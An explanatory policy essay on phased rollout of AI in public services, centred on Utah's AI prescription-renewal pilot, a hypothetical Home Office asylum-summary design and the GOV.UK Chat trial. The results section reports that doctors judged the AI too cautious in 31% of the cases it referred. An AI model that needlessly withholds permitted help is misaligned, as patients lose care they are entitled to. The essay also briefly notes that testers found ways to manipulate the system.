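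In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt, with safety-critical uses spreading slowest. They also think control should go beyond having a person approve each output, and should include monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and fail-safes. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument can't justify a staged rollout of targeting software.

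Starting with a small trial limits the harm a faulty system can do, but it also makes rare errors harder to detect. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in one case out of 500. It would harm about 200 people out of 100,000, but probably no more than one in a trial of 250. There is a 61% chance that a trial of that size would show no such error, and the agency might then expand a dangerous system. With 1,250 people, the chance of missing the problem falls to 8%.

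### A design with four stages

Suppose the Home Office were starting over with its asylum summariser. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the department should set its own before it sees any results.

During **silent running**, the tool summarises new interviews, but caseworkers decide the claims without seeing its output. Specialists mark its summaries alongside some written by people, without knowing which are which. The tool moves to the next stage if it makes serious errors no more often than people do and if about 300 summaries in a row contain no dangerous error, which would put the rate of dangerous errors below 1%. A change to the model, the prompt or the interview format restarts the count. The Home Office tells claimants that it is testing software on their transcripts and that the results won't affect their claims. Claimants have nothing to correct at this stage, but they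 can ask the department to leave their transcripts out of the test.

**Review of every output.** In this stage, specialists compare each summary with its transcript before a caseworker sees it. The department plants known errors to measure how many the specialists catch, which it couldn't do during silent running. The next stage removes this check from most cases, so the decision to move on must depend on the error rate *before* review. Otherwise, a tool that makes many errors could pass because its reviewers catch them. If the catch rate falls below an agreed level, or a serious error makes it into a decision, the tool goes back to silent running. Each claimant receives the summary in a language she can read and has time to correct it before anyone decides her claim.

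During **sampled review**, specialists check a random share of summaries, plus every summary in a case heading for refusal. Sampling is slow to reveal rare faults. If the tool writes 10,000 summaries a month and specialists check 500 at random, a fault that affects one summary in 1,000 will reach about ten claimants a month, but the specialists will have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one example that month. The tool moves to the next stage after several months within the error limit, and returns to full review after a preset number of serious errors. Claimants still get their summaries and can demand that a person check one against the transcript.

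**Wider use.** The department adds offices, languages and nationalities, and the tool has to stay within the error limit for each group, since a good average could hide a high error rate for speakers of one language. Any new task, such as recommending a decision, starts at silent running, and the tool returns to silent running after a model update or an unexplained rise in successful appeals. The department publishes current error rates and records which version wrote each summary, so that if it later finds a fault, it can tell the people affected and reopen their cases.

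Some tools should never leave the second stage, because the harm from one missed error outweighs the cost of checking.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's programme went live in January 2026 under a law that lets the state suspend certain rules while a company tests AI. For $4, a patient can renew one of about 190 medicines. The list includes birth control pills and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but excludes controlled substances and injections. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

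The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in her health and any blood tests that were due. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

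| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would be stricter than the agreement's. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker review than the agreement requires.

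Utah skipped silent running, one of the stages in the four-stage design. Before the launch, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with clinicians' but didn't test renewals. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state can modify or cancel the pilot, but outsiders can't tell what result would lead it to do so.

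The company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, explain how it will use their data, and give them a way to complain to the state. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI. However, the agreement exempts the system from keeping a medical record and making it available to patients, so they may struggle to find out what the system got wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, later listed better record-keeping among the pilot's improvements, along with clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug.

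### What the results show

The state published the first five months of results in May.

| What doctors judged | Result |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, of all cases | 72% |
| First doctor agreed, of recommended renewals | 91% |
| First or second doctor agreed, of recommended renewals | 97% |
| Doctor agreed with the AI's decision to pass the case on | 69% |

In the other 31% of cases that the AI passed on, doctors thought it had been too cautious. When the first doctor didn't approve a recommended renewal, it was because she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

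The 97% figure is generous because it counts the AI as right if either doctor agreed with it. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, but might also have questioned some that the first approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not have known that anything was missing.

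KUER, a public radio station, has reported more recent figures, which Nonalgorithmic summarised. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two doctors both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they make up more than 2% of them. Doctronic says no patient has been harmed. Even if it would have heard about every injury, zero injuries in 600 cases is compatible with a true injury rate of up to 0.5%.

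Nobody knows how this compares with ordinary renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says a covering doctor often approves ordinary renewals from a queue, with little review of recent tests or changes in the patient's health, but it acknowledges that data on how carefully doctors check are limited. The state could get a baseline fairly cheaply by mixing a few hundred ordinary renewals with the AI's and having the same reviewers mark them without knowing which came from the AI.

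About three months after launch, the state said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Outside testers had found ways that someone might manipulate the system, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### The doctors' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. Without one, they said, a patient could stay on the wrong treatment for years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

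The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That answers the call for an immediate halt but not the concern about later phases. The board's clinical argument is weaker if human doctors often skip the reassessment too. Its complaint about consultation is stronger, because ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five people overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

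The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, objects to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It argues that agreement with doctors doesn't establish safety by itself, and wants tests of whether the system misses significant problems or treats some groups worse. This position is compatible with staged adoption because it asks for better testing. A commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, suggests testing whether the system has access to a patient's laboratory results and doctor's notes. Public documents don't show that it does, and "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

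### A chatbot that stayed in testing

The British government tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the text of the government's website, in stages. Staff tried it first, and in late 2023 the Government Digital Service opened it to about 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

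The team still concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for an official site, and it found a few hallucinations. Some users played down the risk of errors because they trusted the government's brand. The team kept the chatbot off the public site and worked on it, then began a larger trial in November 2024 with up to 15,000 business users. New York's chatbot, by contrast, stayed online for almost two years after reporters showed it was telling businesses to break the law.

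The British trial is good evidence that an agency can hold a tool back after disappointing results. It is weaker evidence about human review, because nobody checked each answer before a user read it, and the chatbot gives information without deciding anyone's case. The published figures also measure satisfaction rather than error rates.

### When agencies don't follow the stages

Mello warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI quickly leads to many others. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026, the state's experiment included pilots by three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI), and two large health systems had signed on. The state also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

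Supporters can reply that each expansion requires the regulator's permission. Doctronic's agreement bars the company from using its waiver for any service outside its proposal. That is much safer than the unplanned spread of chat tools at Veterans Affairs. But requiring permission protects patients only if the regulator has time to examine each request, and 40 proposals could overwhelm a small office.

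Another objection is that review will shrink once managers expect savings. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found it too cautious. Patients might benefit, but the earlier results wouldn't apply to the retuned system. The state's AI office said it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An agency can resist pressure to cut review by leaving savings out of its budget until the tool has passed the test for less review.

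The Home Office is the best example of a rollout that dropped the checks from its pilot. Specialists reviewed every summary in the pilot and about 1% or less afterwards. The department simply didn't follow the policy of staged adoption, but a policy that agencies tend to abandon halfway is less useful than it appears on paper. The OECD found few updated reports on what happened after government pilots, so it is hard to know how common this is.

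Putting a time limit on permission would help. Doctronic's waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to another 12, so the company can't count on keeping it. A ministry that builds its own tool faces no such limit, but parliament or an inspectorate could impose one by making permission lapse unless the ministry publishes its error rates and passes the next test.

The objection about catastrophic mistakes is harder to answer. Learning from errors is acceptable when a doctor can correct a prescription the next day, but not when the error is an army's strike on a school. Silent running exposes some errors safely, but it is unlikely to provide enough cases to rule out a rare catastrophe. Supporters of staged adoption should accept that AI be kept out of these roles, at least until someone finds a better way to test it in them. Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to leave out military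 AI is consistent with this.

### Should AI work without a reviewer?

Some researchers think staged adoption is too cautious, because a reviewer can make a good system worse. In *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now*, a 2025 essay in The New York Times, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research drew on studies, including the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which AI alone outperformed doctors who had its help.

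Rajpurkar and Topol propose dividing the work between doctors and AI instead of having both do all of it. A doctor might take the history and let the AI analyse it, or the AI might start and leave the rest to the doctor. The AI could also handle some routine cases alone and pass the others to the doctor. They developed the idea for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). Rajpurkar also co-founded a company that makes AI for radiology, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

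The argument has since become stronger because newer systems are more accurate and reviewers of a very accurate system can add more errors than they remove. In such cases, requiring review could lead to deaths.

Evidence from real services supports dividing work between AI and people more strongly than it supports full autonomy. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used image recognition to decide which breast scans needed two radiologists and which needed one. This cut the reading work by 44% and found at least as many cancers. But a person still read every scan, and the software wasn't generative.

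A high score on written cases also doesn't show that an AI can do the whole job. Drug Topics (2026) quoted a pharmacy critic of the Utah system, who pointed out that the system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril.

It may also be worth helping reviewers improve before removing them. The American physicians who worked on the NOHARM cases had useful ideas that GPT-5.4 lacked, and removing the physicians would have lost those ideas. This argument is weaker if agencies spend years trying to help reviewers and still get no better results than from the AI alone.

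Without a reviewer, it is also less clear who answers for a mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and insurance. Nonalgorithmic describes how responsibility under automated renewal could be split between the company, a doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms limit damages and require patients to go to arbitration. A state could fix much of this by making the company fully liable, which would also give the company a reason to keep checking.

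For some decisions, accuracy isn't the only consideration. A person facing deportation may reasonably want a human to hear her case, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes on average. Someone who needs more cholesterol tablets at midnight may not mind if a machine decides, provided she can still reach a doctor.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI systems to meet common standards before they practise, as doctors do. A version of this is one of the models Utah is considering. Federal regulators would evaluate the system's training, the state would supervise the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could still act against it afterwards. The residency would need pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement lacks.
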